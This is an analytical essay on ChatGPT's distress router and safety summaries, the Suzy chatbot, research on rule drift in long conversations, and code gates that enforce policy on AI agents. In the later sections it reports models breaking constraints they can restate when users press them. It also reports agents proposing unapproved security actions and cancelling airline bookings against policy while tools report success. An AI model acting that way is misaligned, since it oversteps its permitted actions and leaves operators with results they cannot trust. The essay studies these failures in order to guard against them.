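OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a safety use for routing on September 2. When the system detected signs of "acute distress", it would soon send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

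Testing had begun by the end of the month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router judges each message separately and that any switch to another model is temporary. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. He also said the message might go to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics instead of a reasoning model.

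OpenAI changed the destination again on October 3. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update had made GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model, as good as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions. Sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT.

If a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, OpenAI instead sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. When it described this system, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It can alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account, and in 2026 it added a way to connect users at risk of suicide with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis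 may struggle to set this up. ChatGPT's reply is therefore the only intervention many suicidal adults get, so it matters which model writes it.

### What triggers a switch

OpenAI says that the router's choice depends on the context of the conversation, but has not explained how it detects distress. The router could be a trained classifier, a prompted model or a combination, so nobody outside the company can say whether it is prompt-based. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions classifiers that assess content in real time, but in a passage about blocking harmful material, not routing. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it is also unclear how sensitive a topic has to be to trigger the router.

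Some users investigated the routing themselves. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, including technical records that named the model behind each reply. Some replies came from an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but a similar request, "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", went to the safety model. Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.

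Lex concludes that the router reacts to affection, not danger. One pair of requests can't establish that, because the second differs from the first in both the praise and the name, and it came at a different point in the conversation. All the exchanges also came from one user, who had an unusual way of talking to ChatGPT. They do show that the router sometimes rerouted messages that showed no sign of distress.

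Even these switches may not have been mistakes by OpenAI's standards. The company treats unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT as a risk in its own right, and a user who names the chatbot and speaks to it fondly might appear to have one. OpenAI says it distinguishes healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment that crowds out real relationships, but it hasn't said whether the router does. Without a published definition, outsiders can't tell whether a switch was a false alarm or what the policy intended.

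In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment and 0.01% of psychosis or mania, besides the 0.05% with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even with no overlap, these add up to fewer than one message in 1,000, which suggests that a precise router would rarely act. When risky messages are this rare, a router will inevitably reroute some other messages too. If OpenAI published the share of messages that it reroutes, users could see how far it exceeds these estimates.

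The opposite error, missing someone in danger, is harder for users to spot, and no independent test of the router's miss rate seems to exist. The closest outside evidence is about ChatGPT Health, a separate product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study led by a team from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, in which the product showed its crisis alert inconsistently, even when users described specific plans to harm themselves. The router may use a different detector, so the finding doesn't directly apply to it. But a specific plan ought to be among the easiest signs to detect, so the result is a good reason to run the same test on the router.

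### How much a correct switch helps

The benefit of detecting a risky message depends on how much better the second model is than the first. For someone using GPT-4o in late 2025, the difference was large. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the reduction was 39%. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so these figures are approximate, but they are fairly convincing evidence that the updated GPT-5 did better.

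If the router caught 80% of the risky messages sent to GPT-4o, and the messages it missed were no different from the ones it caught, undesired answers would fall by about 0.80 × 52% = 42%. Even a perfect router couldn't reduce them by more than 52%, because the second model also gives bad answers.

For people already using the default model, the October update probably did more than the router. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 Instant before and after the update. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93% on difficult mental health conversations and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. The gains on self-harm were smaller, from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting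 scores.

The addendum gives no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so it doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 Instant had caught up with it. If the claim is right, the change was a good one and made the router less important. When a user's usual model is also the safest available, a missed warning sign doesn't change which model answers. Improving the default model protects everyone who uses it, including people whose distress no detector would notice.

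Switching one message at a time could return a user to his usual model while he is still at risk. Suppose he writes that he can't see the point of anything, the safer model asks whether he is thinking about suicide, and he answers "sometimes". That word is harmless on its own, so his usual model might answer it. OpenAI says the router uses the context of the conversation, so it may well handle this case, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of the earlier conversation that includes. Keeping the safer model in place for several messages after each detection would be a simple precaution.

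### Users' objections

The first complaint was that users weren't told when ChatGPT switched models. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it planned to reroute conversations, but only in cases of acute distress. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported criticism that the switching felt patronising and that OpenAI hadn't been open about when and why it happened.

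The second was about choice. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Users couldn't turn the routing off. On OpenAI's own forum, a subscriber complained in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the switches disrupted ongoing work and that chats couldn't be locked to GPT-4o. Support staff had explained that the switching was part of a safety routing test.

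Users complained about over-triggering when OpenAI held a question-and-answer session on Reddit about a later model, GPT-5.1. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical, according to The Decoder. The biggest issue was still rerouting without consent, but users also said the router had reacted to romantic language, fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games, and grumbling about work. Some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through a hard day, said it had become less dependable for them. The Decoder cautions that the people on this forum are unusually engaged and don't represent most users.

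OpenAI replied briefly. Turley compared safety routing to the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models, and said the aim was always to give answers that follow the company's published guidelines for its models. In the Reddit session, staff answered only a small fraction of the questions and promised to work on the feedback. OpenAI did not offer a way to opt out in either reply.

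The complaint about the lack of notice seems the strongest, because a label is easy to add. By the time of the Reddit session, some replies carried one that read "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may feel judged when a label appears, but neutral wording would reduce that. The demand for an opt-out is weaker, because a distressed person who is deeply attached to GPT-4o would be among the most likely to use it and among those the safeguard is meant to protect.

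The complaint about over-triggering is hard to judge without the router's false alarm rate. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that blocks the reply, because the user still gets an answer, and this justifies a fairly sensitive trigger. But it can still hurt someone, such as a grieving person who notices that the second model sounds colder.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. This ended the argument over switching users away from that model, but it didn't settle whether users should be able to refuse a switch.

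### Safety summaries

A router that reads only one conversation can't detect a warning sign in another. A user might describe a violent grudge on Monday and, on Thursday, ask an ordinary-looking question about someone's daily routine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long to consider it.

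In effect, the summaries lengthen the history window without putting every old conversation into the prompt. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to use them when replying, but doesn't say whether the router also uses them.

OpenAI tested these changes, along with new training on warning signs that build up within one conversation, on simulated high-risk conversations. It reports how much more often the model gave the intended safe response:

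| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would eliminate three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which would eliminate only an eighth.

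At least a third of the responses in the long suicide and self-harm conversations fell short before the update. The share of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it started at 67% or lower. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in a different set of difficult long conversations. The newer test was presumably much harder, perhaps because the danger became clear only gradually. A reliability figure for "long conversations" therefore means little without a description of the test.

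OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. That means at least 13% of the factuality scores were below 5, and the share could be far higher if most of the errors were small. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models did the scoring, or how serious the errors were. A wrong date would hardly matter, but a summary that attributed a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist writing about him could make ChatGPT respond to her with needless caution.

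The scores also cover only the summaries the system wrote, so the average can be high even if the system fails to write one after many worrying conversations. OpenAI has not published how often that happens, or what share of the summaries are about people who were never at risk. It did test ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

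Users have little control over this feature. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that turning off the memory setting doesn't stop ChatGPT from using earlier context in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* adds that this applies even in temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. A good reason for this is that someone planning to hurt another person could otherwise switch the safeguard off. However, the help pages explain how to view and correct ordinary memories but describe no such option for safety notes. Given the factuality score, a way to dispute a note would be useful.

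### Newer models and the same safeguards

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model several times since then, and each new model can make the safeguards around it more or less important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes safety tests for an August update, including long simulated conversations in which a model plays a user and tries to draw out unsafe replies. In the self-harm conversations, 96.7% of the previous model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers. The share of messages that broke the policies therefore tripled, though a version from earlier in the year had done worse, with 81.6% complying.

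OpenAI says that undesirable replies didn't become more common when it tried the new model with real users, and that it will keep investigating the discrepancy. The simulated conversations may have been much harder than typical ones, or the safeguards around the model, which OpenAI left out of its safety tests, may have made up for the decline. Testing the complete system on the same conversations would help distinguish these explanations and would be much more informative about the router.

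In October 2026, ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans and to GPT-6 Luna on the free plan and the paid Go plan. The October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* don't mention safety routing, so it isn't clear whether the router still works as it did in 2025. Late that month, the help pages on memory still described how ChatGPT uses earlier context for safety. OpenAI is also extending this idea to business customers whose data it promises not to keep. Its existing safety systems check each of these customers' interactions separately, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a method for detecting risks that become visible only across several interactions.

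### How Suzy handles a risky message

Suzy's developers have published much more about their router. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman et al., 2026) describes a chatbot that supports patients between clinic visits, for example by helping them cope with cravings or find a support group. Users may raise subjects that few other chatbots have to handle regularly, such as overdose, withdrawal and doses of addiction medication. In such cases, the team wanted Suzy to direct people to medical help rather than give medical advice.

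The language-model version began with a single prompted router, which routed messages among all of the chatbot's functions, including the safety response. When a panel of experts tested it, its safety decisions didn't match theirs well enough. The developers rewrote its instructions several times and tried different models, but the mismatch remained. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples labelled by experts and put it in front of the router.

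This is some of the most direct evidence that rewriting a controller's prompt may not be enough to fix its safety decisions. But it comes from one team using outdated models, and a current model might follow the same instructions well. Comulada and colleagues also don't report how often the first router and the experts disagreed.

In the revised design, a message takes the following path:

1. The safety router reads the message before any other model does.
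2. If the message suggests an urgent risk, such as self-harm or harm to others, it goes to a dedicated safety path. Suzy immediately responds with a safety disclaimer, which includes scripted information on how to reach human support and emergency contacts.
3. If the risk is unclear, the message goes to a "dig deeper" path, where Suzy asks questions to find out how serious the situation is.
4. If the message seems safe, it goes to the original router, which chooses among general conversation, wellness techniques, community resources and help with preparing for an appointment.

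Because the order is fixed, the original router can't skip the safety check. It might mistakenly give a breathing exercise to a patient who wanted a support group, but it never receives a message that the safety router has recognised as urgent. The scripted information also makes the response to a crisis more predictable, because the contact details don't depend on what a model writes. One patient said that case managers and therapists sometimes don't respond at 10 o'clock at night, so the script needs to include a service that is open then.

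The "dig deeper" path is a good idea that ChatGPT's router, as OpenAI describes it, lacks. A router with only two options must either treat "I can't do this any more" as an emergency or let it through. A follow-up question takes a few seconds to answer and can reveal whether the user means his job or his life. But it helps only if the router interprets the answer correctly, and Comulada and colleagues don't specify how much of the earlier conversation the router receives. If it receives only the newest message, it could classify a reply of "both, I guess" as safe.

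The rest of the system depends on how often the safety router detects risky messages, because any that it classifies as safe get an ordinary reply. Comulada and colleagues describe no separate automatic check on the replies. An auditor that reads each draft would give the system a second chance to catch the risk, but users would wait longer for a reply.

### Testing by experts, not patients

To create training examples for the safety router, four experts each read a different set of 50 messages. A language model wrote the messages based on real patient questions with varying levels of risk. The experts answered yes, no or maybe to whether Suzy should show the safety disclaimer for each message. They differed in how much risk they would tolerate, and the team chose to err on the side of caution.

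Two hundred messages are enough to adjust a model's behaviour, but they leave few for testing it. Comulada and colleagues write that the new design "substantially improves safety triage", but they give no detection or false alarm rates from before or after the change. Because each expert labelled different messages, it is also impossible to tell from the labels how often two experts would make the same decision. If they often disagreed, even a very good router could match them only part of the time.

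The study's patient results come from an earlier chatbot that used menus, buttons and keywords instead of a language model. In 2022, eight patients tried it and gave it an average usability score of 93 out of 100, against a benchmark of 68. They took 49 seconds on average to find a helpline. These results are weak evidence about the current version, in which users type freely and a model has to recognise danger in whatever they write.

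No patients tested the language-model version for this study. Five peer recovery coaches, who have been through recovery themselves, helped design it, and seven members of the research team tested it by playing patients in eight prepared scenarios. Experts are good at judging whether a reply is appropriate, but they may express distress more clearly than someone who is intoxicated, ashamed or unsure about wanting help.

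A pilot with patients taking medication for opioid addiction was under way when the study came out in May 2026, along with a trial of whether Suzy reduces substance use. Neither will reveal risky messages the router missed unless someone also reads a sample of the messages it classified as safe. Suzy's developers can do this more easily than OpenAI, because they have far fewer conversations to read and risky messages are probably much more common among their users.

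## Whether rules stated in a prompt hold through a long conversation

A prompt-based controller has to follow its safety rules on the fortieth message as well as on the first. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether language models can do this with ordinary rules, such as a required format or a research budget. None tested a controller or a safety auditor, so they are better evidence of how written rules fail than of how often a safety rule would fail.

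### How compliance changes over many turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the three tests. The researchers collected 1,446 rules that real users had given to chatbots about the style, format or length of replies, such as "Don't use any pronouns". They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a user gave one or more rules and asked everyday questions. An LLM judge checked the replies of 11 models. A reply counted as accurate only if it satisfied every rule in force at that point.

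| Rules given | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random points | 27% | 9% |

The 63% is partly an effect of the scoring, because the models had one rule to satisfy at turn 1 and three at turn 50. A model that kept each rule in 80% of its replies would keep all three in only 51%, if the failures were independent. But rules added gradually do seem harder to follow, since accuracy after the third rule was added was lower than in conversations that started with all three.

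The decline is hard to see in shorter dialogues. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one rule per dialogue and tested them between turns 3 and 12. On average, the models answered the question and kept the rule in 90.9% of tests at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Results varied far more by model than by turn. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time.

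Zhu and Yuan also ran two smaller tests up to turn 50. In the first, with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's score fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. The second scored only whether the model kept the rule, and GPT-5.4 kept it in 11 of 12 scenarios at both turns. Twelve scenarios are too few to rule out a decline as large as the one in the first test.

### Models that break rules they can restate

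A model that breaks an early rule may have lost track of it. Two of the experiments tested this by asking the model to restate its rules in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't act as a reminder in the original.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces a test called DriftBench. Seven models received 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a spending limit or a minimum sample size. In the pressured runs, a simulated user asked for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". The models wrote a final proposal on the sixth turn, and an LLM judge compared it with the brief.

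The main measure is the "knows-but-violates" rate. A pressured run counts towards it if the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate and the judge found at least one hard constraint stretched or violated in the final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and four of the seven models exceeded 50%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, and six models exceeded 50%.

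The problem is less serious than its name suggests. In 91% of the runs that counted under Opus, the model had stretched a constraint without clearly breaking any. Some departures from the constraints also came before any pressure. In a turn-by-turn check of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge found a departure in 42% of proposals at turn 1 and 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's compliance barely changed under pressure.

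Still, pressure led to real violations. Human raters, who didn't know which model or condition each proposal came from, found a clear violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure, compared with 2 of 26 written in a single turn.

Zhu and Yuan saw the same pattern in their main test, where models could restate the rule in 70 of 79 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 43 of those 70. The exact share is doubtful because Gemini couldn't restate the rule in any of ten tests in a smaller follow-up. Without Gemini, models could restate the rule in 27 of 32 failures.

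Some of these failures come more from difficulty with counting than from losing track of a rule or not following it. In a follow-up with six other models, all five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something in the reply. A controller that only has to name the next agent wouldn't have this difficulty.

### What repeating the rule can fix

Repeating the rule on every turn is an obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on why the model broke the rule.

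The first possible cause is forgetting. When a conversation in SEQUOR outgrew the amount of text a model could read at once, the software dropped the oldest turns, and a rule from the first turn could disappear with them. Repeating the rule fixes this completely. A rule can also stay in the text but receive less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a small model that had to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. The model used only French in 78% of the eight-turn conversations. When the researchers increased its attention to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the figure rose to between 84% and 91%. Each setting was tested on 32 conversations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

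Another cause is competing instructions. A later request can conflict with the rule, and the model's own earlier replies can act as examples to copy. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models obeyed the system prompt better when researchers replaced those replies with neutral ones, and best when the models ignored the whole history. Repeating the rule makes it more recent but leaves the competing text in place. In SEQUOR, accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever a new rule replaced an old one, then fell faster than before. This suggests that models follow a rule better when it is recent, although Canaverde and colleagues didn't test repeating the same rule.

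Pressure from the user is harder to counter. In Kruthof's tests, a simulated user's requests for more novelty and more components lowered compliance more than a neutral "Continue." did, even though the user never asked the models to break a constraint. In a separate set of runs, the models had to review the brief after turns 2 and 4. This cut the knows-but-violates rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed it for Llama or the two Gemini models.

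Asking a model to check its own work didn't help either. The final proposals usually included a checklist of constraints, but none of the checklists flagged any of the 282 departures that the judge found in the five commercial models. When Kruthof had a second model name the broken constraints after each turn, only Flash-Lite clearly improved. In a support chat, the pressure might come from a user who insists that he is fine and wants the chatbot to stop mentioning helplines, and a controller could give in even with the safety rule still in its prompt.

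Zhu and Yuan tested how well models recover from a failure after a reminder. A single reminder led to full recovery in 49 of the 79 cases and no recovery in 12. They then tried a stronger method on four models, repeating the rule on every turn, checking each reply and allowing up to two retries. At turn 12, this method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 54% to 78%, compared with 66% for a single reminder. Zhu and Yuan attribute about 62% of the recovery to the repetition alone, which added about 13% more text to process.

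Repetition is cheap enough to be worth doing, but as the AROMA study showed, even a fresh instruction on every turn is no guarantee.

A repeated rule can also be out of date. After a user had changed or withdrawn a rule, the models followed the old version in 1 of 35 tests, but in 26 of 35 when the software kept repeating it. The software therefore has to remove notes about the user's current state, such as an instruction to keep him with the crisis agent, once they no longer apply. Permanent rules, such as auditing every reply to someone at risk, don't have this problem.

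### How much history a controller should see

These results may understate how reliably controllers follow rules. In SEQUOR, the user gave each rule once, and the model then wrote full replies for many turns. A controller such as AutoGen's selector, by contrast, receives its instructions again with every call and returns only the name of the next agent.

The danger is greater if the controller runs as one continuous conversation, with its instructions at the top and all its past decisions below. Suppose it has rightly skipped the auditor on 20 harmless turns, and on the 21st the user is at risk. If models copy their earlier replies, as the IHDec result suggests, those 20 decisions make the controller more likely to skip the auditor again.

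Making a fresh call to the controller with a short history window avoids most of this problem, because the rules then make up much of the prompt and there is little earlier text to weaken their effect. But the controller also loses evidence about the user from earlier in the conversation.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, measured this loss on Chinese group chats about suicide. Models rated a user's risk from either a segment of about 19 messages or only the user's one suspicious message. Without the other messages, GPT-5's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 72.0 to 69.2 out of 100. GPT-4o mini's fell from 65.7 to 60.8, while a few models scored slightly higher. The true value of context is probably larger, because Wang and colleagues found their segments by searching for messages with a known warning word or phrase, which excluded conversations that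 had no such message.

In another test, models received only the first part of each conversation. They detected few suicide attempts, the most urgent category of risk to the user, until they had received most of the messages. Some of that delay may be because the suspicious message could come anywhere in the segment.

A moderate window of past interactions may capture much of the benefit. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) predicted later suicidal thoughts from teenagers' social media activity. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was 0.65 with only the latest interaction and levelled off at about 0.72 with 15. However, few teenagers had more than 15 interactions, so the data could hardly have shown a benefit from a longer window.

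### A risk that no three messages reveal

A short window works worst when every part of the conversation looks harmless. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define such cases as conversations that are unsafe as a whole, in which every turn scores below the alarm threshold on its own but a score that takes earlier turns into account crosses its threshold.

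In a hypothetical example, a woman sends a chatbot ten messages, four of which contain a mild warning sign. The auditor raises an alarm when it can see at least three signs.

| Turn | Subject of her message | Signs in the last three messages | Signs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feeling like a burden since she lost her job | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | A pasta recipe | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Finding a new home for her cat | 1 | 2 |
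| 5–6 | A film to watch | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Giving her sister access to her bank account | 1 | 3 |
| 8–9 | A dripping tap | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | A card thanking an old friend "for everything" | 1 | 4 |

An auditor given the whole conversation flags the risk at turn 7. With a three-message window it never does, because the window never contains more than one warning sign at a time. Cho's four-message window would contain two at most, and only a window of seven or more messages would contain three. Repeating the safety rule wouldn't help, because the auditor already has the rule but is missing the earlier messages it needs to apply it. The woman might only be moving abroad, but the whole conversation is reason enough to ask her about suicide.

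The controller could choose role agents based on only the last few messages, while code sends the auditor the whole conversation. If each turn adds 200 tokens, an auditor that reads the full history every turn would process 255,000 tokens over 50 turns, compared with 29,400 for a three-turn window. The extra processing seems justified for a service that people use in distress.

A model can also keep a running list of mild warning signs, much like ChatGPT's safety summaries, and the software can add that list to a short window of recent messages. This takes less compute, but it works only if the model records the user's mention of rehoming a cat at turn 4, when it still looks ordinary.

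Another option is to let an alarm affect later turns. Ash, a mental health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), monitors its own replies more closely for up to five turns after a classifier confirms a suicide risk. In the example, though, no single message would have triggered the alarm.

### Measuring an auditor's detection rate by turn

The closest measurement comes from *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, in which the company Sword Health tested its own system. The system reads all earlier turns along with the new message. Psychologists labelled 400 simulated conversations turn by turn. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns. It first flagged risk on the same turn as the psychologists in 146 of the 264 risky conversations, one turn late in 37, and two or more turns late in 55.

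Psychologists don't always agree on which turn to flag. When more than one flagged a conversation, their flags were more than one turn apart in a quarter of cases. Sword Health found no decline in detection in longer conversations, but only 47 conversations had 19 turns or more. The test also looked at whole conversations, and a long conversation gives the system more chances to raise a flag, so its detection rate on each turn could fall without affecting the result.

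Another approach is to score each exchange separately, as the researchers did in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). They acknowledge that this can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones, and suggest scoring each turn again together with the conversation up to that point. An experiment on an auditor could do this as follows:

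1. Clinicians write 200 passages with one clear sign of risk, 200 with several mild signs spread over ten turns, and a harmless version of each.
2. Software places every passage in ordinary conversations so that it ends at turn 10, 25 or 50. Using the same passages at each position keeps the difficulty equal.
3. Several clinicians, working independently, mark the first turn on which the auditor ought to act.
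4. Code calls the auditor on every turn, showing it nothing from later turns.
5. The researchers repeat the test with windows of three messages, ten messages and the whole conversation. In each case, they try stating the rules once at the start and repeating them after the newest message.

For each position, the researchers would report the detection rate, the delay in turns and the false alarm rate. Two hundred passages at each position are about enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%. The researchers should also count false alarms per conversation, because at a rate of 2% per turn, about 64% of harmless 50-turn conversations would contain at least one if the errors were independent.

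Turns in the same conversation are probably not independent tests of whether a prompt's rules hold. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors in chatbot replies across 705 conversations and found that a factor detected on one turn tended to recur on the next. An analysis of whether rules hold should therefore treat each conversation as one unit, because 50 turns from one user provide much less information than 50 separate conversations.

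Comparing the settings would help identify the cause of any decline. If detection late in the conversation fell only when the rules appeared once, the rules would be losing their effect, and repeating them would fix this. If it fell only for mild signs with short windows, the auditor would be missing evidence. The researchers could then let a controller decide when to call the auditor and record how often it did so at the same positions.

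## Two experiments that moved safety rules from the prompt into code

A gate is a guardrail written as ordinary code, so it applies its rule the same way on every turn. Developers may therefore prefer a gate when they can't rely on a model to follow a written rule. Two experiments from 2026, one on plans for responding to cyberattacks and the other on changes to airline bookings, measured how often models broke a written rule and what happened when code enforced it. Neither experiment involved a safety auditor or a distressed user.

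### Response plans for 200 security incidents

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 closed cases from a financial-sector security operations centre (a team that handles cyberattacks). For each case, a model read the alerts and drafted a response plan for a human analyst to review. It could choose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine from the network, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine. Isolating or restoring a machine required approval, because either can interrupt business or destroy evidence.

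Each model drafted every plan under two prompts. Both prompts listed the actions and marked the ones that needed approval. One also stated the policy, with a line for each rule. The table gives the share of plans that broke at least one rule.

| Author of the plan | Without the policy text | With the policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Human analysts | 0% | (no prompt) |

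The same text slightly reduced violations for GPT-5.2 and more than doubled them for Claude. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the total number of unapproved restorations stayed between 422 and 435 in three reruns of the whole experiment.

Barbieri and colleagues don't claim to know why Claude got worse. Several lines about restoring and isolating machines may have made those actions look like expected steps. The models also had no way to obtain approval, so they could comply only by leaving the action out. A model might reasonably propose a restoration and expect the analyst to get it approved, so a violation here is much milder than restoring a machine without permission. Still, a developer who added the policy text without measuring the result would probably have assumed it made Claude safer.

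### How the software repairs a plan

After the model finished a plan, a program checked it against four rules. A plan had to include isolation of the machine if the alerts showed a particular kind of break-in, and it had to collect evidence before restoring a machine. The other two rules required approval for restoring and for isolating. Barbieri and colleagues give the example of a plan with only one action, restoring a machine:

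1. The program looks for mandatory actions that are missing. In this case there are none.
2. It checks the order. Nobody has collected evidence before the restoration, so it inserts that step and records a violation.
3. It checks for approval. The case file contains no approval for the restoration, so it removes the restoration and records a second violation.
4. The analyst receives a plan to collect evidence, along with the two records explaining the changes.

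In the experiment itself, the plans broke only the approval rules. The program removed 466 actions from the 800 plans, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. The plans still contained just as many of the actions the analysts had taken.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because agreement with the analysts could hardly have fallen. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so removing one could never remove an action that an analyst had taken. For isolations, the researchers took their evidence of approval from the way they had translated the analysts' tasks into actions, not from approval logs. The models proposed 35 isolations that the analysts hadn't carried out, and the program removed 35. An isolation therefore seems to have counted as approved only if an analyst had performed it, which would also help explain why the analysts never broke a rule.

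The program is still useful, because it removes every action that lacks approval on file, whichever model wrote the plan. After the repairs, 93% to 98% of the proposed actions matched the analysts' own, compared with 67% to 83% before. A real security team might prefer to keep the unapproved actions and send them to someone who can approve them. Barbieri and colleagues found that this option lowered the match with the analysts' plans, since the extra actions stay in the plan.

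They considered using an LLM judge instead of the program but rejected it because its verdicts could vary. Code suits this task because whether an approval is on file is a question of fact.

### Gates in front of an airline's database

A forbidden action does more damage when no analyst reviews it first. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents that could change an airline's bookings directly, on 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service problems. The agent's prompt contained the airline's policy, but the booking tools didn't enforce it. If the agent asked to cancel a ticket that couldn't be cancelled under the policy, the tool cancelled it and reported success.

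This made most mistakes hard to notice. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. An operator reading the transcript might have seen a satisfied customer and a completed request.

Reddy and colleagues put four gates between the agent and the tools, one each to block cancellations that the policy didn't allow, wrongly priced baggage, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hadn't read. The policy also stayed in the prompt, so the rules were copied into code rather than moved.

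In one task, a simulated customer lies to get a cancellation:

1. The customer's booking doesn't qualify for cancellation, but he gives the agent a false time that would make it qualify.
2. The agent believes him and calls the cancellation tool.
3. Before the tool runs, the gate looks up the booking and checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip.
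4. The booking doesn't qualify, so the gate rejects the call and returns the reason. The database doesn't change.
5. The agent reads the reason and can explain to the customer why it can't cancel.

With the gates, the agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts across several models and settings. Without the gates, they succeeded at most once in 16. Repeating the policy in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the customer had misled the agent about the facts. The gate checks the airline's records instead of using the customer's account.

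Across all 50 tasks, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat on the same tasks showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

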